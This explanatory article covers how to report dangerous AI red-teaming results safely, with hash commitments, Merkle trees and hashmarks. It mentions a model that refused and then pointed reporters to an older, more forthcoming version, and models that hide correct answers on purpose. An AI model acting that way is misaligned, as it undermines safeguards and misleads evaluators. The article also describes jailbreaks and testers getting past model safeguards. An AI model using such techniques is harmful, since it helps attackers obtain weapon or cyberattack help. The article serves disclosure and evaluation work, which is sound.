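# Reporting dangerous AI test results securely: hashing, masking and restricted channels

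## What a dangerous test result contains and who needs to see it

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities before and after release. In red-teaming, a common form of this testing, testers act as attackers and try to get a model to do what its developer wants to prevent, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. As safeguards, developers of large commercial models train them to refuse such requests and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

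The best proof that a model gives dangerous help is the help itself. Testers who publish it make it available to every reader, but if they withhold it, readers have to take the claim on trust. Some workarounds are technical, such as publishing a fingerprint of a text instead of the text. Others restrict who may read what, and when.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with reporters. An AI company had hired one of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a chatbot before release. He asked the newspaper to withhold the name of the pathogen in his conversation, and his confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot. The reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One found some of the proposed strategies realistic,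 and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI responded that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Readers cannot judge this for themselves because the newspaper left out most of the disputed passages.

### The parts of a report

An invented transcript can show which parts of a report are dangerous. In eight messages, a tester talks to an imaginary Model M about an imaginary machine that the model's developer does not want anyone to start. The tester asks what the machine is for (message 1) and gets a general answer (message 2), then asks how to start it (message 3) and gets a refusal (message 4). The tester asks again in message 5, and the model answers in message 6, "Set the blue dial to 7 and wait 12 minutes." The tester asks whether they can hurry this step (message 7), and the model replies that hurrying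 spoils it (message 8). The instruction in message 6 is made up and harmless, but it stands in for a step in making a weapon. The other seven messages contain nothing dangerous. However, if message 6 were removed, a careful reader could still work out from message 8 that the missing step involves a wait.

The transcript is the full record of the test: all the prompts and outputs, any tool calls (actions the model takes through other software), the settings and the times. Much of its value as evidence comes from the routine messages, which show that Model M refused once and then complied, and that the tester never mentioned a dial. If the tester had asked in message 5 whether the blue dial should be at 7, message 6 would be much weaker evidence.

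Message 6 is the hazardous output, meaning output that could help someone cause serious harm if it became public. Hazardous output is a type of information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. Bostrom calls specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, a data hazard, and the dial setting is one of these. An idea hazard needs no details, because a general approach may be enough to guide a well-prepared person. An attention hazard can involve facts that are already public. Pointing at them does harm because it helps someone looking for a way to do damage choose from a vast number of options.

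Removing the numbers from message 6 does not by itself make a report safe, because a summary explaining that the secret lies in the blue dial still passes on the idea. A table of scores can also do harm if it shows an attacker which model to open and which subject to ask about. Bostrom also warns that clumsy concealment can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

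Model M complied without a jailbreak. When a model refuses and the tester needs one, the report also contains the attack prompt, which can be worse to publish than anything the model wrote. Message 6 answers only one question, while someone with a working universal jailbreak can ask follow-up questions and have the model explain whatever was unclear. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) advise against posting a powerful jailbreak on social media because others could use it to harvest dangerous information before the developer has fixed the vulnerability. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models.

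A draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2026, puts this into numbers. The scale adds up scores on four counts:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already at hand
- breadth, or how many different tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
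- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

A technique that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0. A tester who posts the prompt publicly therefore raises the flaw's severity.

An output can sometimes be more dangerous than the prompt that produced it. A correct recipe still works after the developer blocks the prompt, and Anthropic allows graders to raise the rating when a single output is serious enough, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software. A prompt can also remain useful after a fix. When reporters from The New York Times asked Claude about a crop disease for which Anthropic had tightened its filters, the model refused and suggested continuing with an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic told the newspaper that the fallback was deliberate,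 because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

The result also includes a score, which may be a severity rating or a success rate. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a success rate gives information that no single transcript can. If the tester repeated the conversation 50 times and Model M gave the dial setting in 9 of them, the rate would be 18%. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend including such a figure in reports about a model's outputs. Their standard report form also has fields for the system, the times, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and the policies it violates.

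The test conditions are the least dangerous part of a test result, but reports often omit them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that "Claude" can refer to several model families and versions, with or without extended reasoning, on the company's website or inside another firm's product. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the tester's location, which matters for local law. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

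### Who needs which part

To reproduce and repair a failure, the model's developer needs the attack prompt and test conditions more than the output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The output helps the developer decide how urgent the repair is. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. It is impossible to tell from one case whether a fuller or more cautious report would have received a better response.

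A failure in one model may transfer to others, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out in its case for shared reporting channels, so other developers need the prompt to test their own systems. They have little use for what Model M wrote about the dial, since the test will show whether their own models produce something similar. Each extra recipient also makes a leak of the prompt more likely.

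Governments want to know how large the risk is and whether to step in. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute tests safeguards to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Testers can sometimes show officials the evidence in person instead of sending them a document or publishing it. In April 2026, a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security showed jailbroken AI to members of the US House of Representatives in a closed-door demonstration, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026).

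A dispute two months later showed what happens when a government acts on evidence that the developer has not properly seen. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, and the company switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and judged that it showed a model finding simple software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a lot to lose, and the government may have known more than it passed on. But the two sides were arguing about severity without an agreed record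 of the evidence or an agreed scale for measuring it. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it called for a shared standard so that developers could sort new findings and describe the risk to governments in consistent terms.

The information scientific reviewers need depends on the claim they are checking. They need message 6 and knowledge of the machine to judge whether the dial setting is right. For the 18% figure, they need the number of runs, the rules for counting a success and perhaps a sample of transcripts. They can check both claims without receiving a jailbreak that still works.

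Longpre and Appel propose informing the public last, after developers, the firms that host or build on the model, and government agencies. The public still has a claim to know. Some of the scientists who spoke to The New York Times feared that news articles could guide attackers, but hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. The public needs to know that the problem exists, roughly how big it is and whether anyone has fixed it, and most of that can wait a while.

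In computer security, coordinated disclosure means that the finder of a flaw reports it privately first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. The time before the flaw is made public is called the embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that under the older norms, an embargo lasted a few months and the finder could warn other affected parties in the meantime. They contrast this with the bug bounties that AI companies now run, which pay outsiders to report flaws and have them sign agreements that can silence them indefinitely.

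### Four questions to ask of any report

For the eight messages, keeping the dangerous content secret means that nobody outside the chosen group can learn or reconstruct "7" and "12 minutes". Masking replaces chosen parts of a transcript with placeholders and leaves the rest readable. It would hide the dangerous content in message 6, but message 8 would still reveal the wait.

A text file doesn't show whether the tester has edited it since a given time. The tester could have changed the recorded dial setting after reading a critic's objection, or cut a message that gave the model the answer. A hash commitment, which is a published fingerprint of the text, lets readers detect changes made after that. It doesn't reveal whether the tester made up the whole conversation beforehand.

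Whoever receives a transcript needs to check that the named model produced it, since anyone can type eight messages and put "Model M" at the top. They can run the prompts again, but a failed repeat does not show that the transcript is fake, because models change. Google told The New York Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious of the questions that scientists had put to earlier ones. The developer can also check its own logs, if it still has them. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customer data to be kept for 30 days.

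Sometimes readers cannot even ask this question about a particular model. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a covert test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the GAO labelled the models A to D, withheld its prompts and did not reveal which company's model had produced which attack plan. Readers have to rely on the GAO's reputation, and none of the four companies could reproduce its own model's failure from the published version alone.

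Checking whether a test result is as dangerous as the tester claims takes someone who knows the subject. A transcript can be secret, unaltered and genuine, and still be worthless to an attacker because its instructions are wrong. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published a chatbot test with the sensitive parts redacted and compared the output with the scientific literature. The answers fell short of a complete protocol but were accurate enough to be meaningful to a trained person with access to a laboratory. That finding is more useful than a label of "dangerous" or "harmless", though outsiders still have to trust whoever made the comparison.

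Even a correct answer adds little if anyone can look it up. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a similar approach in the rating framework it released in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a zero for capability gain means no improvement on existing models and tools, so a rating from 2026 may not mean the same in 2028. Both scales deal with cyberattacks, and neither would help to grade message 6 if the dial stood for a step in growing a pathogen. The Forum is taking comments until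 21 December and advises against relying on its framework before then.

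## Using a hash to fix a transcript without showing it

The tester who holds the eight messages from Model M can use a hash to prove next year that message 6 has not changed, without letting anyone read it until then.

### Hash functions

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

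SHA-256 is one-way, meaning nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash. Anyone who wants the text has to guess it, hash the guess and compare the hashes. SHA-256 is also collision-resistant, meaning nobody can find two different texts with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes, but finding one would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

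A hash function can stop protecting a transcript as attacks improve. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. AI may speed up the search for attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-found attack on a new digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither target is a hash function, and the attacks do not currently affect any system in use. A tester who expects to keep a transcript unpublished for decades should be ready to hash it again with a newer function before the old one fails.

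### From transcript to commitment

A commitment is a published value that lets its owner prove later what a text said when the value was published. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the text, and binding, meaning that its owner cannot use it to verify a different text.

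The tester can build one from SHA-256 as follows:

1. Save the whole transcript, including settings and times, as one file, m.
2. Have a cryptographic random number generator draw a secret, r, of 256 bits.
3. Put r in front of m and hash the two together: c = H(r || m). H is the hash function, and the two bars mean "joined end to end".
4. Publish c with a trusted timestamp, and keep r and m private.
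5. To open the commitment, give r and m to a chosen reader, who computes the hash and compares it with c.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for auditing AI services, gives the same formula with the secret at the end. Either order works as long as everyone knows in advance how long the secret is. Otherwise the tester could cheat by moving the boundary between the secret and the transcript. If the secret comes first, for example, the tester could later claim that message 1, at the start of the file, was part of the secret, and the same c would match a transcript that begins with message 2.

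The first step is easy to get wrong because a hash covers bytes, so an extra space or a different kind of line break makes the check fail even when the words are the same. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this dependence on exactness a key drawback of cryptographic methods for disclosing training data. One remedy is to agree on a single way of writing the file. Anthropic does this for the software flaws that its Claude models find, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). It uses JSON, a common format for structured data, with sorted field names, no spaces between elements and a fixed character encoding. A tester with only one transcript can instead keep the original file and never save over it. Losing r is as bad as losing the file, because nobody can open the commitment without r.

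The timestamp has to come from someone other than the tester, who could otherwise backdate it. Timestamping services sign a hash together with the current time, without seeing the transcript. The tester can also publish the hash in a printed newspaper or on a public blockchain, where old entries are very hard to change. These methods establish only the latest date the transcript could have been written. If the hash appeared on 1 March, the transcript existed by then, but the tester may have written it years earlier. To show that the file is also no older than a certain day, the tester can include something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's stock prices.

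Opening the commitment to one reader lets that reader prove the transcript's contents to others, even though it doesn't make the transcript public. An ordinary leaked text file can be dismissed as a forgery. But if the reader leaks r and m together, anyone can use the published c to check that this is the text the tester committed to.

### Guessing the masked words

Suppose the tester skips the secret and publishes the plain hash of the full transcript, H(m). The tester also posts a masked copy, in which message 6 reads "Set the blue [masked] to 7 and wait 12 minutes" and nothing else is masked. The hash is meant to let readers check the full version later, but it also lets them find the missing word.

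An attacker takes a list of 50,000 English words, puts the first into the gap, hashes the whole transcript and compares the result with the published hash. If they differ, the attacker tries the next word. Only "dial" will match. An ordinary laptop can compute 100,000 hashes a second for a short text, so trying the whole list takes half a second. The match also confirms the guess, which makes the attacker more certain than someone who inferred the word from context. With two masked words there are 2.5 billion combinations, and the search takes about seven hours on the same laptop. Masked numbers are even easier to find. If the dial runs from 1 to 10 and the wait is between 1 and 60 whole minutes, an attacker who knows the rest of the sentence has 600 combinations to try.

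An attacker can do this even though the hash is one-way, because they only need to hash guesses, not reverse the hash. Hashmarks, benchmarks that publish their correct answers only as hashes, have the same problem because answers are often short.

The secret r prevents this attack. To test the word "dial", the attacker must now also guess r, which has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every value for this one word would take more than 10^51 years. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, even unlimited computing power would not reveal the word, because well over half of the wrong words also have some value of r that gives the published hash. A complete search would leave the attacker with tens of thousands of possible words.

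The tester could also use those other values of r to cheat, but finding one that opens an existing commitment to a wrong word would take around 2^256 attempts. A tester who planned the fraud before publishing could look for two transcripts with the same hash, which would still take about 2^128 attempts. Binding therefore depends on the limits of real computers, while hiding holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, at least for a gap of one word.

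Programmers often call r a salt, and many systems store salts openly. A public salt stops an attacker from using a table of hashes prepared in advance, but here r must stay secret, because an attacker who knows it can include it in every guess. It also has to be random, since a date or the tester's name would add only a few more things to guess. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines how companies might prove that they are running a certified AI model, defines the input to a commitment as a message together with a value drawn uniformly at random.

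### Opening one message at a time

Critics need the whole file to check a single hash of it. But they may only want to see message 5, to confirm that the tester did not mention the dial before the model did. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, lets the tester reveal that message alone and prove that it came from the hashed transcript.

The tester draws a separate 256-bit secret for each of the eight messages and hashes each message with its own secret. This gives eight hashes, L1 to L8. The tester then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then a single hash called the root. Only the root goes into the public timestamp.

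```
                    root
             /                \
        H1234                  H5678
       /     \                /     \
     H12      H34          H56       H78
    /   \    /   \        /   \     /   \
   L1   L2  L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

To open message 5, the tester hands over the message, its secret and three sibling hashes: L6, H78 and H1234. The reader then works up the tree:

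- hash the secret and message 5 to get L5
- hash L5 with L6 to get H56
- hash H56 with H78 to get H5678
- hash H1234 with H5678 to get the root, and compare it with the published one

If the two roots match, message 5 was the fifth message in the file when the tester published the root. The reader learns nothing about the words of the other seven messages. Doubling the number of messages adds only one sibling hash, so a conversation of 1,024 messages needs ten.

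In this example the reader receives L6, the hash of the dangerous message. If the tester had hashed the messages without secrets, the reader could run the guessing attack on message 6. The reader could also do this if all eight messages shared one secret, because opening message 5 would reveal that secret.

The tester can also open every message except number 6. A reader then has seven messages with their secrets, plus L6, and can check the whole masked transcript against the root. The hash tree does not prevent leaks from context, such as the hint in message 8. The project behind *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), for example, stored hashes of confidential test questions instead of the questions, but a check before release still found 5,669 matches with the question text because the model had repeated the questions in its answers.

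The tester has to decide how to divide the transcript into pieces before publishing the root. If message 6 is a single piece, nobody can later open "Set the blue dial to" and keep the number hidden. A tester who expects to need that can give each word its own secret and place in the tree, but this reveals how many words there are.

Selective opening also lets a dishonest tester mislead readers. If the tester pasted the answer into message 3 but opened only messages 5 and 6, the result would look like a clean success. Readers should therefore ask for everything except the dangerous passages and be suspicious of any other gap.

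### What an opened commitment proves

If the check succeeds, the reader knows that this exact text existed by the date of the timestamp and that nobody has changed it since. If the tester and the developer later disagree about what the original report contained, they can use the commitment to settle the dispute.

The hash doesn't show that Model M wrote the text or that the instructions work, because anyone can hash an invented transcript or incorrect instructions.

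Before the publisher reveals the text, an outsider knows even less, because the hash's 64 characters could come from an empty file or from no file at all. The hash does let outsiders detect later whether the publisher failed to release the promised text or released one that doesn't match.

Someone also has to keep the evidence and let qualified people see it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) advises against publishing exact attack prompts and recommends storing them securely with the outputs, settings and scoring records, so that authorised auditors can inspect them. It also suggests timestamped submissions to help settle disputes and protect researchers' credit. A hash commitment would let an auditor check that the stored file is still the original.

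### Published hashes of withheld findings

Few AI researchers seem to have published hashes of findings they were holding back, and the clearest cases come from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of these flaws had not yet been fixed, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. They acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

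They published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working attacks, including some on web browsers and a way around a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They acknowledge in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

The post describes each value as the hash of a document and doesn't mention a random secret, so the document's secrecy depends on the hash function being one-way. That is reasonable for a long attack program, which nobody could guess exactly, but it would not protect a one-line answer about a dial.

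Anthropic has since turned the idea into a public ledger, which by 2 November 2026 listed 7,349 hashes, each covering the details of one finding (Anthropic, 2026). At first the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once the maintainers have received the report. After the disclosure period ends, it names the project and publishes the full record for anyone to check. The record includes the severity that Claude and an outside security firm had assigned when Anthropic computed the hash. If the firm later changes its rating, Anthropic shows the new one next to the old one, so readers can see how well the early judgements held up.

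The dates are the weak point, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To know when a hash became public, an outsider needs an independent copy of the page from that time.

A hash also cannot force its owner to reveal the hashed text on schedule. Shortly after the ledger appeared, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were past the company's 90-day limit and still unrevealed. He also noticed that the ledger left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already publicised. The dashboard included that flaw by November. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could have counted the overdue findings from the public page.

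*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a smaller example, describes a test of AI agents, models that act through other software, against hidden malicious instructions. Its author is withholding the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper is public, but the record of each run includes the set's SHA-256 hash. Readers who later receive the attacks can use the hash to check that they have the same set that was used in the test.

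None of these cases involves a jailbreak transcript or dangerous biological advice. Hashing suits software flaws unusually well because the finder can publish everything once maintainers have fixed the flaw. A correct recipe for a weapon never becomes safe to publish, so the finder could only ever show the hashed text to a few chosen readers.

Mathematicians have used encryption for a similar purpose. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set AI systems ten research questions whose answers they already knew. They uploaded their proofs in encrypted form, to be unlocked just before midnight on 13 February, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Ramanujan Machine (2026) did the same with some of the formulas in a challenge that summer. Encryption works well for answers that will soon be public, but it is a poor choice for hazardous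 output because anyone who has downloaded the encrypted file can read the text if the key leaks. A hash avoids this risk because it does not contain the text.

### Leaving out unfavourable runs

A tester can also mislead readers with valid commitments. For example, a tester who doesn't know how to start the machine might want to claim that Model M revealed it. The tester could invent ten transcripts, one for each dial setting, and publish their hashes under different names. When an expert later confirms that the right setting is 7, the tester opens the commitment for that setting and never mentions the other nine.

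A milder version of this is possible with honest transcripts. Suppose Model M gives the dial setting in only 2% of conversations. A tester who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.98^50). If the tester commits to one successful transcript and shows nothing else, readers cannot distinguish this model from one that complies every time.

AI companies' announcements leave similar gaps. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) published attempts at all ten questions, but for some of them staff had picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed this and called the process less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. When the company later announced AI solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, at a cost of less than $2,000 each, the blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without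 success. Earlier failures don't make a proof any less correct, but a claim about how often a model gives dangerous help has to count the failed attempts too.

The remedy is to fix the plan before the first run and then account for every run. The plan should name the model and version, the prompts, the number of runs, the rule for counting a success and the allowed reasons for discarding a run. If the prompts are dangerous, the tester can publish a commitment to the plan instead of the plan itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes questions about whether a report mentions hashes of such non-public plans and whether the testers ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it.

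The tester would number the 50 conversations behind the 18% figure in the first section and put all of them, including refusals and crashes, into one hash tree. The tester would then publish the root and the score for each conversation, and a reviewer would pick some conversations at random and ask to see them. If 5 of the 50 records are blank or don't match their published scores, a random pick of 10 will include at least one of them 69% of the time. The reviewer must choose after the root is public, because a tester who knew the choice in advance would only need to get those ten right. Guo and colleagues use the same principle to audit AI companies. Their auditor checks a small random sample of answers, and the sample size needed depends on how often the company cheats, not on the total number of answers.

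Publishing a separate hash for every run would reveal how many tests someone is running and when, which a company may not want competitors to know. Publishing one root a day hides the number, but readers then cannot count the runs themselves and must rely on the total given in the plan.

What readers can check with a ledger of hashes depends on what the publisher chooses to include. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, and it marks withdrawn findings instead of deleting them. But the ledger only covers findings that the company has reported or plans to report. By Anthropic's count, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Nobody can check that percentage against the ledger, because Anthropic doesn't have to include the rejected candidates.

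Registration also cannot reveal runs made before it. A tester can try 500 prompts in private, keep the one that works best, and then register a sound plan for 50 runs with that prompt. The resulting rate would be accurate for that prompt but would give little indication of how hard the prompt was to find. The developer's logs might show the earlier attempts, unless the tester made them from another account.

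## Checking dangerous answers and illegal images against hashes

A test of dangerous knowledge needs an answer key, which can be as dangerous to publish as the output it marks. Questions about biological weapons, published with their answers, would be a handbook for anyone who downloaded them. But if one organisation keeps the key private, everyone else has to ask it to mark their models. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing the questions in full and the answers only as hashes, so that developers can mark their own models without being able to read the key.

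Websites check passwords in much the same way. The site stores a hash of each password, hashes whatever the user types at login and compares the two. A thief who copies the database gets only the hashes. In a hashmark, the model's answer takes the place of the typed password.

### How experts build a hashmark

Bricman's protocol needs several experts in a dangerous field and an auditor, who collects their work:

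1. Each expert writes questions with short correct answers and hashes each answer together with its question. The auditor receives the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the other experts wrote, without the hashes.
3. The experts answer the questions they can, leave the others blank, hash their answers in the same way and return the hashes.
4. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, then any question on which the hashes disagree.
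5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions, each with the hash of its answer.

The auditor never receives a readable answer. If four experts return the same hash, they gave the same answer, and the auditor can rely on that agreement without knowing the answer. An expert who leaves a question blank doesn't learn the answer either.

Suppose an expert on the imaginary machine from the first section asks for the catalogue name of the part behind the blue dial. If all four experts write "corvane spring", the question stays in. If one writes "Corvane spring", the capital letter changes the whole hash, and the auditor cannot distinguish this from a wrong answer. Likewise, a model that replies "It's the corvane spring" is correct but scores nothing, so a hashmark can underestimate a model unless the question specifies the exact form of the reply.

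Every question therefore needs a single correct answer with a single spelling. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its SMILES code, which describes a molecule's structure in a line of text. The same molecule can have several valid SMILES codes, so the question must include a rule for choosing one.

The answer must also be hard to guess. Anyone can work out the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both words, so Bricman asks for answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous". Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because the fields with the most standardised names also have complete lists of those names, which an attacker could hash.

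The agreement step removes questions that only one expert can answer, and these may cover the rarest and most dangerous knowledge. It also keeps any question on which all the experts make the same mistake. Bricman's paper describes the protocol but reports no trial, so it doesn't show how many questions would remain.

### What it costs to guess an answer

In the previous section, a secret random value protected a hashed transcript from guessing. A hashmark cannot use one, because developers scoring their own models need every input to the hash except the answer. It uses the public question as the salt instead. An attacker has to start again for each question, but can still hash guesses until one matches.

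Bricman's main defence is to make each guess slow. With SHA-256, the laptop from the previous section could try every part in a catalogue of 100,000 in one second. Bricman instead uses Argon2id, a hash function for storing passwords that is designed to use a lot of time and memory. He sets it to make 128 passes over 100 MiB of memory, so one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. The memory requirement also makes it harder to speed up the search with specialised chips.

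At that rate, trying the whole catalogue takes 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days on one core. The work divides easily, so 1,000 cores need only 100 minutes. The table shows the time needed to try every possibility for different kinds of answer:

| Answer | Possibilities | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Dial setting (1 to 10) | 10 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
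| Dial setting and wait (1 to 60 minutes) | 600 | 10 hours | 1 minute |
| One name from a list of 100,000 | 100,000 | 69 days | 100 minutes |
| Two names from that list, in order | 10 billion | 19,000 years | 19 years |

If a rented core costs 5 cents an hour, finding the single name costs the attacker about $83. That might put off someone who is merely curious, but not a group seriously trying to build a weapon. The choice of question affects the cost much more than the speed of the hash does. Making the hash ten times slower would raise the cost only tenfold, while asking for a second name from the list would multiply it by 100,000.

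Slow hashing also delays honest users. A developer who tests a model on 500 questions, with one answer to each, needs a little over eight hours to hash the answers on one core. With 50 answers to each question, as in the 50 runs behind the 18% figure in the first section, hashing takes about 17 days, or less if some answers are identical, because the developer only has to hash those once.

### Objections to hashmarks

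An attacker with a language model can check the model's replies against the hash instead of working through the catalogue in alphabetical order. Suppose a model names the corvane spring, the correct answer, in only 2% of its replies. It would nearly always fail the question on a single try, but 100 replies would have an 87% chance of including the right name (1 − 0.98^100), and the attacker could check them all in at most 100 minutes on one core.

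Bricman raises this problem himself and concedes that only the slow hash and the salt limit it. He replies that a hashmark is meant to make recovering the answers take a lot of computation, not to make it impossible, and that a model which finds the answer within 100 tries already held some of the knowledge. The second point is only partly convincing, because the model in this example could not pick out the right name from its 100 answers. The attacker uses the hashmark to find out which one is right. Slow hashing also gives less protection as models get better at producing a short list of plausible answers.

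Telling a developer only how many answers were right, and not which ones, would help but would still not be safe. An attacker could change one answer and submit the set again, and a lower total would show that the earlier answer was correct. Bricman considers cryptographic accumulators, which compress a whole set of answers into one value, but these would reveal more than the total because anyone could use the value to test a single answer.

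Someone could also use a hashmark to train a model in dangerous knowledge. This might be worse than leaking the answers, since the model could then answer other questions too. Bricman argues that the marking provides little feedback for such training, because it only shows whether an answer is completely right or completely wrong. The slow hash also means that each round of marking takes a lot of computation.

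A developer can lie about the result, either by reporting a low score for a capable model to avoid regulation or by claiming full marks to get attention. Outsiders can repeat the test on a model they have access to, but not on one that is still inside the company. Bricman accepts that his protocol is useful only to developers who genuinely want to know what their models can do. He hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method covered later, could one day confirm a reported score.

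The public questions are themselves an information hazard. Bricman cites a document from an al-Qaeda computer, according to which the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons were easy to make. A hashmark could draw similar attention, and the visible effort to hide the answers may attract people who enjoy breaking codes.

One remedy is to publish a very large number of questions, most of them harmless, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern dangerous knowledge, a model could score 90% without answering any of them, or 10% by answering all of them and nothing else. Bricman thinks such extremes are unlikely. He also considers encrypting later questions so that only someone who has answered the earlier ones can read them, but this would concentrate attention on the few that remain public.

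A hashmark only measures the answers a model gives, and a model may give a false answer even when it has the correct one stored internally. Bricman mentions existing techniques that change a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful, but expects them to become less effective if a model develops a deliberate strategy of hiding correct answers. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge if outsiders have reproduced the result.

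### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Ordinary hashes can't be used to recognise a slightly altered copy. A similarity hash is designed to change only a little when the content changes a little. A simple version for text divides a sentence into overlapping runs of three words and hashes each run separately. "Set the blue dial to 7 and wait 12 minutes" has eight such runs. If someone replaces "and" with "then", five of the eight stay the same, so a computer can recognise the two sentences as near copies.

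This tolerance would solve the spelling problem in hashmarks, but it would also make the answers much easier to recover. Suppose an attacker has the sentence with "dial" and "wait" masked, and a list of 50,000 words to try. With one hash of the whole sentence, the attacker has to guess both words at once, which can take an ordinary laptop about seven hours. With a separate hash for each run, the attacker can find the words one at a time, in at most 100,000 guesses, or one second. Similarity hashes therefore suit a checker that already holds the forbidden text or keeps its list of hashes private, but they are a poor choice for a public answer key.

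Perceptual hashes apply the same idea to pictures. One simple method shrinks a picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour to the right. This gives eight comparisons per row, or 64 in total. A resized or recompressed copy might differ from the original in two or three of them, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half.

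The operator has to choose how many differences still count as a match. If the limit is ten and unrelated pictures agree on each comparison only by chance, about one unrelated pair in 100 million would match. An operator who checks each picture against a database of five million images would then get a false match for about one innocent picture in 20. Working systems use longer hashes for this reason.

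Online platforms use hash matching mainly to find known images of child sexual abuse. A platform can compare each upload with a database of hashes of known illegal material and block any match without a person having to look at the picture, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

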